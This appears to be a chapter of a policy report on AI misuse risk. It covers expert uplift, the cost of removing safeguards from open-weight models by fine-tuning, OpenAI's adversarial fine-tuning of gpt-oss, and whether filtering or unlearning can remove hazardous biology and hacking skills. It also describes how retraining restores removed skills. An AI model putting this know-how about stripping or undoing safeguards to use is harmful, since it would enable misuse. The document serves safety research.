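Some biosecurity commentators argue that trials with novices test the wrong people. Trained users know what to ask and can spot a bad answer, so they should benefit from a better model before novices do. A government or company that waits for novices to succeed in a trial would therefore act too late. Past cases give the argument some support. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science, and US investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a biodefence researcher.

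The usual reply is that experts have less to gain, because they already know much of what a model could tell them, and that novices are far more numerous. Whether this answers the objection depends on how one measures uplift. In an invented example, a model raises a novice's chance of success at some task from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, and a specialist's from 20 to 30 per cent. The novice's uplift is fivefold and the specialist's only 1.5-fold, but the specialist gains 10 percentage points and the novice 0.4. Novices would have to make 25 times as many attempts as specialists to add the same number of successes. A trial can estimate the gains, but not how many people in each group would try.

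Anthropic's tests contain evidence for both sides. Several experts who tried Mythos Preview independently concluded that the model helped most where the user knew least, which supports the reply. One of them cautioned that people may not notice errors outside their own field, which would make the model seem more helpful there than it is. The tests of Mythos 5.1 support the objection. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes more often, while others carried them forward. Its science fellows found that they needed their subject knowledge to phrase questions so that they got useful answers.

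These observations are compatible if the people who gain most fall between complete novices and leading specialists. A trained biologist from a neighbouring field can already work in a laboratory and recognise many errors, and may lack only one kind of knowledge, which a model can supply. The generalists in the crop exercises fit this description. Hong and colleagues found no sign in the laboratory trial that prior experience changed the effect of models, but they had recruited people with hardly any experience, so the trial provides little evidence on this point.

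Trials of how much models help trained people with laboratory work would address this directly, but they are harder to run. Experts are scarcer than novices and differ more from one another, so two groups of ten might be unequal from the start. Researchers could instead ask each expert to do two matched tasks, one with a model and one without, and compare that person's results. According to the co-author writing for METR, they would still have to define success in new research, which has no established procedure to check the work against, and would need closer oversight because the work itself could be dangerous.

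## What it costs to turn a model to another use

The biology trials measured what people could do with the models that researchers gave them. Someone who has a model's weights can also change the model, usually by fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing to use a skill it already has, or it can teach the model a skill it lacks. These are quite different changes, but people in policy debates often quote a single price for changing a model, most famously about $200.

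### Willingness and skill

Suppose that the Spanish translation program in the earlier example can translate contracts, but its developer trained it to refuse them. A firm that wants contracts translated only has to change when the program uses an ability it already has, while a firm that wants Finnish translation must still pay the full €53,500. Learning that the refusal can be removed for €100 doesn't help a firm estimate the cost of adding Finnish.

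The cost of reaching a harmful outcome with an existing model can be split in the same way:

$$C = C_{\text{willingness}} + C_{\text{skill}} + C_{\text{outside}}$$

The last term covers everything beyond the model, such as a laboratory or materials. The sum is a simplification, because one round of training can change both willingness and skill, but it shows why a small willingness term is ambiguous. Unless the skill term is zero, removing the refusal leaves the user with a model that cooperates but gives bad answers.

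A model's willingness is usually easier to change than its skill. The developer trained the model to refuse, and changing that requires no new knowledge of the subject. Teaching a skill means finding examples or exercises that contain it, and harder skills generally need more.

### Where the $200 figure comes from

Removing the safety features of Llama 2-Chat 13B while retaining its performance costs less than $200, according to a footnote in *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report on open-weight models by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). The footnote cites *BadLlama*, a paper that Gade and colleagues published in October 2023. Meta had released the model, a chatbot with about 13 billion weights, earlier that year.

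The $200 is therefore what it cost in 2023 to make one fairly small model willing to help with harmful requests. The phrase "while retaining model performance" means that the model was about as capable afterwards as before, so the spending did not give it new skills.

The $200 figure is easy to misread even in the government report. NTIA attached the footnote to a sentence about malicious users who exploit what models can already do and "augment them to create more dangerous systems". The cited result supports the part about existing capabilities but does not show what augmenting them costs. *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, quotes the number more carefully, as the cost of destroying the guardrails on Llama 2. The group wanted Meta to test its next model with the guardrails removed, and its argument would hold equally well at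 $2,000. In writing on export controls, however, $200 has also appeared as the price of fine-tuning a frontier model for specialised uses, including military ones. The 2023 result does not support that claim, which is about a model's skills rather than its guardrails.

The cost of removing a model's safeguards has since become less important, because a user may need only to download a model that someone else has modified. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, reported that people had published about 7,000 models modified to lack safeguards.

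No single figure has replaced $200 as the price of skill. Newer studies tend to state a budget and report how much performance improved within it. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used a budget of eight hours on an H100, a chip that data centres use for AI, to raise an open-weight model's success rate on computer-security puzzles for high-school students. The relative gain was more than 40 per cent (a rise from 50 to 70 per cent, for example, is a relative gain of 40 per cent). Fine-tuning was only one of their methods, and some of the others simply gave the model more attempts, so the result is better read as the computing needed to improve a whole system than as the computing needed to teach a model something. The puzzles were also easy, and there were only 36 of them.

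*PostTrainBench* measures how well AI agents can adapt a model on their own. Each agent gets a small model, one H100 GPU for ten hours, and a harmless target such as a mathematics test. It has to find its own data and choose its own methods. The best agent's models averaged 27.9 per cent, compared with 51.1 per cent for the developers' own instruction-tuned versions. One of the agents was built on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since superseded, so current agents would probably do better.

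### OpenAI's test of its own open-weight model

Before OpenAI released two open-weight models under the name gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous a capable adversary could make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity with those of existing models and examined how far further training could raise them.

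Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help that enables them to create known biological threats. OpenAI assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget that might reach seven figures in dollars. This adversary could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI did not report what its own experiments cost.

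The team made one version of the model that almost never refused, and others with extra training in biology or cybersecurity. It compared them with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. For biology, it also compared them with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the specially trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge and scored lower on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, despite extra training aimed at that weakness. On further tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points better than the DeepSeek model with a web browser.

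Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and the use of a browser. On one test, which asked for long written answers about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the training, it exceeded the expert score of about 20 per cent. The rise from zero therefore greatly overstates how much biology the model learned from the training.

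The original model had never refused the cybersecurity test questions, so training could not make it more willing to answer them. A well-equipped team trained it on 264 security puzzles, but this raised its score on professional-level ones only slightly, within the margin of error, and no version did better than o3. In simulated computer networks, where a model has to complete a long chain of steps, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, mishandling tools or giving up on promising approaches, and had little to do with security knowledge. Specialist training did little to correct these problems.

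According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, even after this training. Another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. Their findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

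OpenAI's comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not give the rival open-weight models the same training and so underestimated how capable an adversary could make them. But OpenAI may also have underestimated gpt-oss, because it used limited training data and simple tools, and did not try to restore the biology material it had filtered out of the original training. Even so, a failed attempt by a team using OpenAI's own training methods is better evidence of the model's limits than a failed attempt by a team using ordinary methods.

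OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the answer, which makes outside review important. METR (2025) examined the methods under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what METR published. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, and METR believes that it at least partly addressed the six most urgent. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published the criteria for High. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see the model's scores but not how much higher they would have had to be to stop the release.

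METR also points out a route outside the study's scope. A biology start-up with more resources than OpenAI's imagined adversary might retrain the model extensively for legitimate work and then publish the result. People who could never have paid for that training could then download the improved model for almost nothing.

The study's reassuring result applies to one model in August 2025. Only a month earlier, OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology, and Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open-weight models might reach that level if progress continued. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, treats such tests as necessary before any open-weight release. It recommends that developers consider all the changes later users could make, of which fine-tuning is only one.

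### What the prices leave out

The published figures differ in what they measure as well as in size:

| Figure | Model and year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Under $200 | Llama 2-Chat 13B, 2023 | Willingness only, with performance retained |
| Seven figures in dollars | gpt-oss-120b, 2025 | An assumed computing budget for changing both willingness and skill |
| 8 hours on one chip | Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, 2025 | Better scores on school-level security puzzles, partly from extra attempts |
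| 10 hours on one chip | Small models such as Qwen3-4B, 2026 | Skill at harmless tests, with AI agents doing the work |

All four figures mainly cover computing, which is the easiest cost to count. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, James Zhang proposes describing an adversary by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A price in dollars directly covers only money. Money can buy some of the other attributes, but a small group may struggle to hire a specialist for a project it has to keep secret.

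Expertise is probably the largest omission from these cost estimates. OpenAI's team trains models for a living, and Wallace and colleagues note that a novice probably couldn't have assembled some of their data. If AI agents become good at adapting models, spending on computing will replace some of this expertise. The agents in *PostTrainBench* partly succeeded at adapting models for harmless skills.

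Data can cost more than computing, as in the translation example, and its cost depends heavily on who needs it. NTIA suggests that fine-tuning for cyber operations would most help groups that carry them out often enough to have built up their own records. Like the Finnish publisher with an archive of translated sentences, such a group already has data, so its costs would be a poor guide to a newcomer's.

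Published prices also tend to cover only the attempt that worked. Suppose that each training run for the Portuguese program costs €50 and has an independent one-in-ten chance of producing a usable result. The firm will spend €500 on average to get one, but a report on the successful run alone would list the price as €50. To have a nine-in-ten chance of success, the firm must budget for 22 runs, or €1,100, since $1 - 0.9^{22} \approx 0.90$. OpenAI's cybersecurity work included several methods that added little or nothing, and an adversary would have had to pay for those too.

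Failed attempts cost money, and they can also lead to detection once the model is in use. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional-level set. Someone working on a private copy of a program might be able to make that many attempts, but so many failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

Adapting a model also requires checking whether the adaptation worked. Wei and colleagues observe that this is often easy in cybersecurity, where a program can confirm success automatically. It is much harder in biology. For one of its tests, OpenAI recruited 12 biologists with PhDs to answer 52 questions as a human comparison. That test assessed only written answers, and the laboratory trial described earlier found that these can be a poor guide to practical success.

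Adaptation prices also leave out the original training, because somebody else has paid for it. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the final training run of its V3 model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. It is correct to leave this sum out when measuring the distance for a person who can download the weights, but it would be a mistake to do so when deciding whether to release them, because without the release that person might have to pay for the training or do without the model.

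Even a complete estimate of what it costs to adapt a model would leave out the cost of using it afterward. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of open-weight release, discusses estimates of what it costs to run models through simulated cyberattacks. These estimates use the models' advertised prices and exclude the cost of obtaining computing power, paying operators and gaining access to a target.

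### Why the figures date quickly

Roodman and Bye (2026), writing for the research group Epoch AI, found that the cost of using AI to reach a given benchmark score had fallen about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* calculates the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. That drop of about 725-fold was much steeper than the average, which comes to about 47-fold over 18 months.

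The cost of a given level of performance also fell more slowly as that level aged, by 66 per cent a quarter when it was new and by 32 per cent a quarter two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025), an earlier study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found a slower fall of between 5-fold and 10-fold a year. Both studies use the prices that companies charge, which may be lower than the cost of providing the service.

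These studies measure the cost of getting existing models to reach a benchmark score, not the cost of adapting a model, so dividing the $200 figure by 13 for every year since 2023 would not give a current figure. Cheaper use lowers the cost of some parts of an adaptation project, such as generating practice material or checking large numbers of answers, but has much less effect on the rest. If the computing bill for the Finnish program fell 13-fold, from €1,500 to about €115, the total would drop from €53,500 to €52,115, a saving of less than 3 per cent, because the sentence pairs and the engineer would cost as much as before.

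General progress in AI could lower adaptation costs much more than cheaper computing does. The cybersecurity training in OpenAI's study achieved little because gpt-oss was poor at long tasks of any kind, and developers have strong commercial reasons to fix that weakness. Once an open-weight model has a skill from its ordinary training, nobody needs to pay to add it, and old estimates of that cost no longer apply. The only remaining cost of adapting the model is getting it to comply with harmful requests.

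## Whether a harmful skill can be removed and the useful ones kept

Developers can make a model harder to misuse by keeping a harmful skill out of it, but few will want to if the model loses useful skills too. Separability is the degree to which they can remove or restrict the harmful skill without losing the useful ones.

Researchers use two tests to see whether a harmful skill can be separated from useful ones. In a correlation test, they compare many models to see whether the harmful skill rises and falls with general ability. In a removal test, they try to take the skill out of a model, then measure what else the model lost and how easily the skill comes back.

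A removal test needs a scale. Let *h* be the model's score on the harmful skill without the removal, *h′* its score with the removal, and *h*₀ the score of a model that has none of the skill, for example one that guesses. The share removed is then:

$$R = \frac{h - h'}{h - h_0}$$

The same formula, applied to a useful skill, gives the share lost by accident. Suppose the developer of the Spanish translation program wants it to lose its ability to translate contracts. Before the removal, the program translates 90 of 100 contract sentences correctly and 90 of 100 sentences from private letters. Afterwards it manages 30 and 88, and guessing would get 10 of either. The developer has removed 75 per cent of the skill with contracts and lost 2.5 per cent of the skill with letters. But if a customer can bring the contract score back to 85 with an afternoon's retraining, the removal has achieved little.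 (The numbers are invented.)

### Hazardous knowledge and general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, ran a correlation test on 26 chat models. They wanted to know which supposed safety benchmarks merely measured how capable a model was. They collected each model's scores on 12 general tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled the tests to have the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of tests on which the models differ most. If *B* is the table of scores and PC₁ the list of weights, model *i* has the capabilities score:

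$$\text{Capabilities score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

This one number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the models' results. Ren and colleagues compared it with scores on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless in themselves, but cover knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks. To compare the two, they used Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order in which each measure ranks the models. Without ties it is:

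$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of models and *dᵢ* is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks. A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation with general ability was 0.875 for hazardous biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for computer security. Ren and colleagues print these figures with a minus sign because their safety score rises as hazardous knowledge falls. The correlations with the amount of computing used in training were just as high.

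For comparison, the general tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so hazardous knowledge followed the capabilities score more closely than a typical general test followed another. This is partly because the score combines 12 tests, which smooths out the quirks of each, and almost anything will correlate better with the combination than with a single test. The models also ranged from very small to very large, which pushes correlations up. Among models of similar ability, hazardous knowledge might follow the score much less closely.

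All these models are now old, and newer data are patchier. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on ExploitBench. This benchmark measures how well a model can turn a vulnerability, a flaw that weakens a program's security, into an exploit, a working means of abusing it (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while top US models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). The comparison was somewhat uneven. The testers had switched off system-level safeguards on the US models, and they based K3's overall estimate on ExploitBench alone (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*).

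Three months later Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor made by training K3 further. On Moonshot's in-house test of long coding projects, the score rose from 55.95 to 61.2 per cent, according to Kimi's launch announcement. On its in-house test of exploiting software flaws, the score rose from 33.3 to 81 per cent. Both scores rose, as the older correlations would suggest, but the hacking score rose far more. The two scales are not equivalent, so the comparison is rough, but a small gain on a general test can evidently accompany a very large gain in a harmful skill.

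Two skills can be separable even if their scores are almost perfectly correlated. Among ten firms that make translation programs, for example, the richer ones might buy more text in both Spanish and Portuguese, so their scores in the two languages would rise together. Any of the firms could still leave out the Portuguese text and translate Spanish as well as before. The same may be true of language models, because a developer with a bigger budget collects more text of every kind, including text about dangerous biology, and trains a larger model on it. Ren and colleagues compared finished models without removing anything from them, so they could not tell whether one skill depends on the other or both only share a cause.

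A weak correlation can mislead too. If all ten firms' programs have excellent Spanish, their scores on Spanish contracts may depend almost entirely on how many legal terms each program can translate. Spanish and contract scores would then be nearly unrelated, although a program that lost its Spanish could not translate a contract. The correlation is more useful as a forecast that hazardous knowledge will grow as a developer's models improve, if the developer takes no special measures.

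### Leaving material out and training it away

Data filtering removes documents on a chosen subject from the training data before the model is trained. Since there may be hundreds of millions of documents, it usually makes sense to run a quick, crude check on all of them and a slower, more careful one on those that the first flags. The filter will miss some harmful documents and remove some useful ones. A developer who later wants to change what was removed may have to train the model again, at great expense.

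Unlearning starts from a finished model, which makes it cheaper to try and to revise. The developer assembles examples of what the model should lose and examples of what it should keep, then trains it on both. In outline, the training minimises:

$$L = L_{\text{keep}} + \lambda L_{\text{lose}}$$

The first term grows when the model gets worse at what it should keep, and the second grows when it still does well at what it should lose. λ sets the balance between them. Setting it too low leaves the skill in place, while setting it too high makes the model worse at all related skills. A related method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that its internal activity becomes scrambled whenever it deals with the unwanted subject.

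Unlearning has often failed to last. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities without removing them, so a little more training brings them back. The paper's review of the field also found that unlearning often damages other skills and is hard to evaluate. As with refusals, an ordinary test can't show whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden.

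### Text about dangerous biology

O'Brien and colleagues ran the most thorough public test of filtering. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They trained one model on all the data and withheld documents related to dangerous biology from the others. Their strictest filter removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final phase, and a milder one removed 5 per cent in the final phase. The careful stage of filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

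They measured the harmful knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, but first had to correct a flaw in the test. A model that always picks the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the original questions right, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model judged each answer separately instead of choosing from a list. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, so *R* was close to 1. When the filtered models could compare the answers, they did better than chance but still worse than the unfiltered model.

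The team found no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. But it left virology and medical genomics out of the general-knowledge scores because they overlapped so much with the hazardous questions. This was reasonable when checking for damage to unrelated subjects, though it means the scores don't measure damage in the fields where people are most likely to notice it, such as vaccine work and research on how viruses spread.

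The filtered models resisted relearning the removed knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related biology, whereas methods applied after training typically fail within several hundred steps. The tenfold advantage cited in the Singapore Consensus comes from this comparison. The filtered models also still lacked the knowledge after further training on ordinary encyclopedia text, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working, even though the text had nothing to do with dangerous biology. A company that adapts a model protected by circuit breaking to its own documents could therefore restore the harmful skill unintentionally.

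Three hundred million tokens is not much, about 0.06 per cent of the data the models had already been trained on. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a short round of training could probably run a longer one. They expect good data to be harder to obtain, and note that WMDP, including its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to produce. They do not know how the quality of such data affects the result. Their failed attempts also do not rule out a better method.

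The researchers tried to go further by training models on deliberately false information about the subject. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better. If so, a multiple-choice score can rise without any gain in real knowledge.

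The models were small, had no training as chatbots or agents, and learned only enough biology to get about half of the original WMDP questions right. It is still unknown whether filtering works as well in a model hundreds of times larger. A larger model may learn more from the few documents that a filter misses and be better at working out what was removed.

### Anthropic's filter and the Evo 2 genome model

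When O'Brien and colleagues published their results in August 2025, several leading developers, including Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful material out of training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the effect. Later that month, Anthropic researchers described an experiment in which they removed text that a classifier had linked to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained a model from scratch on the rest. Filtering cut the model's margin over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by about a third, with no significant loss on useful tasks such as coding and general science.

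An *R* of about 0.33 is far below what O'Brien and colleagues achieved on their harder test, but the two teams used different filters, models and questions, so the gap is weak evidence about which filter was better. Anthropic's experiment measured the model only as trained, so it did not establish how quickly further training would restore the missing third.

Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, is a model of DNA trained on the genomes of many species. It can, for example, predict which mutations are likely to damage a gene. Its developers left out of its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals and plants. As they intended, Evo 2 performed poorly on those viruses but still did well at tasks such as judging mutations in human genes. Later in 2025, however, James Black and colleagues reported that further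 training on viral genomes restored part of the missing ability.

Genomes are easier to filter than text in one respect. Databases record which organism a sequence comes from, so Evo 2's developers could choose which viruses to exclude by the hosts they infect. A textbook chapter on infectious disease has no such label, and the same page may help both a medical student and a would-be attacker. But even with clear labels, excluding a whole class of viruses makes the model less useful to everyone who studies them, however good it remains at everything else.

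### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Computer security is a harder case, because finding and abusing flaws in software takes much the same skills as writing it. Moonshot noticed that K3.1 Pro got steadily better at hacking as the company extended its training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a newsletter article on the release, explains that Moonshot traced the rise to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Maier concludes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, though practice on security tasks comes fairly close to doing so.

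Moonshot removed the security material at both stages and kept the general coding tasks. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It then compared the model it was about to release with a version that had kept the material. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software and allowed three attempts at each. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

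| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

With the predecessor's score as the baseline, the share removed was:

$$R = \frac{90.5 - 81.0}{90.5 - 33.3} = \frac{9.5}{57.2} \approx 0.17$$

Moonshot thus gave up about a sixth of the gain over K3 and kept the rest. The likely explanation is that most of the new hacking skill came from general improvements in coding and in persistence at long tasks, which the company did not want to remove. The same issue arises with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, discussed further under cybersecurity.

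The fraction of the gain that was lost, a sixth, depends heavily on how one counts. The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. Allowing three attempts also hides some of the loss, since a less reliable model can still succeed on a second or third try. If attempts are independent, all the tasks are equally hard, and Moonshot scored K3 in the same way, the three Kimi scores correspond to single-attempt success rates of 12.6 per cent for K3, 54.4 per cent for the uncut version and 42.5 per cent for the released one. The loss is then 11.9 points out of 41.8, or more than a quarter of the gain, though the assumptions are too simple for this to be a better estimate.

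The experiment was also poorly controlled, because K3 and K3.1 Pro differ in the amount and kind of training they received. We therefore can't use K3 to tell what K3.1 Pro would have been like with no security knowledge. K3.1 Pro also started from K3 and may have inherited its security knowledge. In that case, Moonshot removed only what the later training would have added. A fairer test would begin before any of the models had been trained on the relevant material, as O'Brien and colleagues did, but that would be extremely expensive for a model with nearly three trillion weights.

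The comparison that Maier describes covers only exploits, so it does not show whether the released model became worse at ordinary programming or at finding flaws for software owners to fix. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect their own software, especially old code that rarely gets a security review. Removing the security material may have weakened that help as much as it weakened the attacks. The comparison also does not show how easily someone who downloads the weights could restore the lost skill with further training.

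Outside testing suggests that Kimi K3.1 Pro still has a great deal of hacking skill. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing long attacks. Neither model completed the hardest range. This is consistent with Moonshot's stated aim, since closed models had already reached that level, but meeting that aim is a much weaker achievement than making a model that can't hack.

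An attacker who finds one open-weight model lacking can download another. By Moonshot's own figures, K3.1 Pro scored higher than DeepSeek's freely available model before the removal, and lower after the removal cut its score by 9.5 points. The removal therefore kept a better tool out of circulation, but attackers still have one at least as good as the model Moonshot released.

### Rare facts and general skills

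O'Brien and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why filtering training data works in some cases and not in others. In their view, precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, so a model that never sees them does not learn it. A broad tendency, such as producing insults or going along with harmful requests, needs no precise knowledge and can arise from almost anything. Other researchers found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggested that a model may need some exposure to harmful material in order to refuse it. O'Brien and colleagues think this is true of tendencies but not of facts.

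Hacking is a skill, rather than an isolated fact or a tendency, and much of it consists of reading code, guessing what will happen and testing the guess. Every programming task gives some practice in this. The hypothesis can be extended to predict that such a skill will be hard to remove, which fits the Kimi result. It also fits the contrast with biology, since O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly all of the measured biology knowledge, while Moonshot removed only a modest part of the measured hacking skill.

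The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two cases differ in too many other ways. O'Brien and colleagues filtered a small model's training data from the start and tested what the model knew, while Moonshot filtered the later training data of a model about 400 times as large and tested what it could do. A small model trained without security data might also fail at hacking, and a very large one trained without biology data might still work out much of the biology. To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would have to withhold biology from one copy of a model and security from another, at the same stage and in similar amounts, and test both knowledge and practical skill in each subject.

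The older correlations were almost the same for biology (0.875) and computer security (0.860). If correlation were a good guide to separability, the two subjects should be about equally hard to remove. Either correlation is a poor guide, or the two removals differed more because of how people carried them out than because of the subjects themselves. The correlations don't show which explanation is right, because WMDP tests knowledge of security and not the ability to break into systems.

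To remove even a fairly narrow body of biology, O'Brien and colleagues discarded about one document in twelve, mostly because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little. They regard better filters as an ordinary engineering problem, which may be right for documents whose subject is clear. But better engineering will not help where people disagree about whether a piece of knowledge is too dangerous to include. The team avoided that question by adopting an existing test as its definition of harm.

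### What a model can look up or work out

A model trained on filtered data can still use a dangerous fact if the fact is in the text it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about dangerous biology and, for each one, gave the models a short scientific summary containing the answer. The filtered models did well. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the summaries, and combining it with filtering worked better than either defence alone. But no combination worked when the team both retrained a model and gave it the summaries.

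Many current models can search the internet, which seems to undo much of what filtering achieves. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model would add little, because a person with the same search tool could find the same information without it. This is only partly convincing, because searching well may be a real form of help, as the trial by Zhang and colleagues suggested. However, each model in the 1,000-question test received the right passage. When it has to search for itself, a model that has never learned a subject may search for the wrong things or rely on the wrong one of two conflicting sources, and a novice could not correct it.

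A model can work out some kinds of missing knowledge by reasoning more easily than others. Much of biology consists of experimental results. A model cannot reliably reason out which of many plausible changes to an organism had a given effect if the only evidence is a result it has never seen. In computer security, however, the flaws are in the program itself, so a model that can read and run the code has everything it needs to find them and can check its guesses immediately. This difference is a better reason than rarity to expect filtering to be more effective in biology than in computer security, although it will weaken as models get better at predicting experiments or running them through automated laboratories.

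The developer of a closed model could filter dangerous biology out of the training data and keep it in a separate database that the model could search only for vetted users. A vaccine laboratory would get back most of what the filter removed, while unvetted users would get a model without that knowledge. This wouldn't work for an open-weight model, because whoever downloads it also controls what it can look up.

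## Perception: from recognising things to watching or targeting people

Developers who filter dangerous biology out of a model can identify the documents to leave out, but in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video, there is often nothing comparable to remove. A car that brakes for pedestrians has to detect people, and so does a camera that watches a crowd or a drone that looks for targets. The field also includes software that looks for cancer in medical scans or counts wildlife, but good and bad uses are hardest to separate in software that deals with people.

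### One computation, several uses

Detection finds each person in an image and usually draws a box around them. Tracking links the boxes from one video frame to the next, so the software treats them as one moving person. Re-identification matches a person in one camera's view with the same person in another's, often by clothing and build. Face recognition compares a face with stored photographs, so it can attach a name.

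A self-driving car needs detection and tracking to predict whether somebody will step into the road. A city studying how pedestrians move between junctions might add re-identification to avoid counting anyone twice. Police could use the same software to follow a demonstrator across the city. In each case the software outputs a list of bounding boxes, positions and identity numbers, which does not determine whether a car brakes, an officer makes an arrest or a commander orders a strike.

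Face recognition works by turning each photograph into a list of numbers. Developers train the network so that two photographs of one person give similar lists. If *f*(*x*) is the list for photograph *x*, the software reports a match between *x* and *y* when:

$$\lVert f(x) - f(y) \rVert < \tau$$

Here τ is a threshold that the operator chooses. A phone compares its user's face with one stored face, while a police search can run the same comparison against everyone in a database. The search needs the database but no new training, and it makes mistakes much more common. At a hypothetical rate of one false match per 100,000 comparisons between strangers, a phone will almost never open for the wrong person, but a search of a million faces will produce about ten false matches. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but miss more of the real matches.

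### Measuring distance by transfer

Machine-learning researchers measure how far apart two visual tasks are by a method called transfer. They train a network on a source task, reuse what it has learned, and see how many labelled examples (images with the correct answer attached) a new task then needs. If reaching a chosen quality at task *t* takes $n_t$ examples from scratch and $n_{s \to t}$ examples when starting from task *s*, then:

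$$\text{share of data saved} = 1 - \frac{n_{s \to t}}{n_t}$$

A value of 0 means the source task did not help, and a value near 1 means the new task needs almost no additional data. The measure covers only the data needed for adaptation, but it quantifies something people otherwise judge by intuition.

*Taskonomy* (Zamir, Sax and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to 26 ordinary tasks, such as finding edges, estimating how far away each surface is, and telling a kitchen from an office. Its dataset has 4 million photographs of rooms in about 600 buildings, each with an answer to every task, so differences between tasks could not come from differences between pictures.

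They began by training a separate network for each task. Each network had an encoder, which turns an image into an internal summary, and a decoder, which turns the summary into an answer. They then froze the encoder from the source task and trained a small new decoder to do the new task from its summaries:

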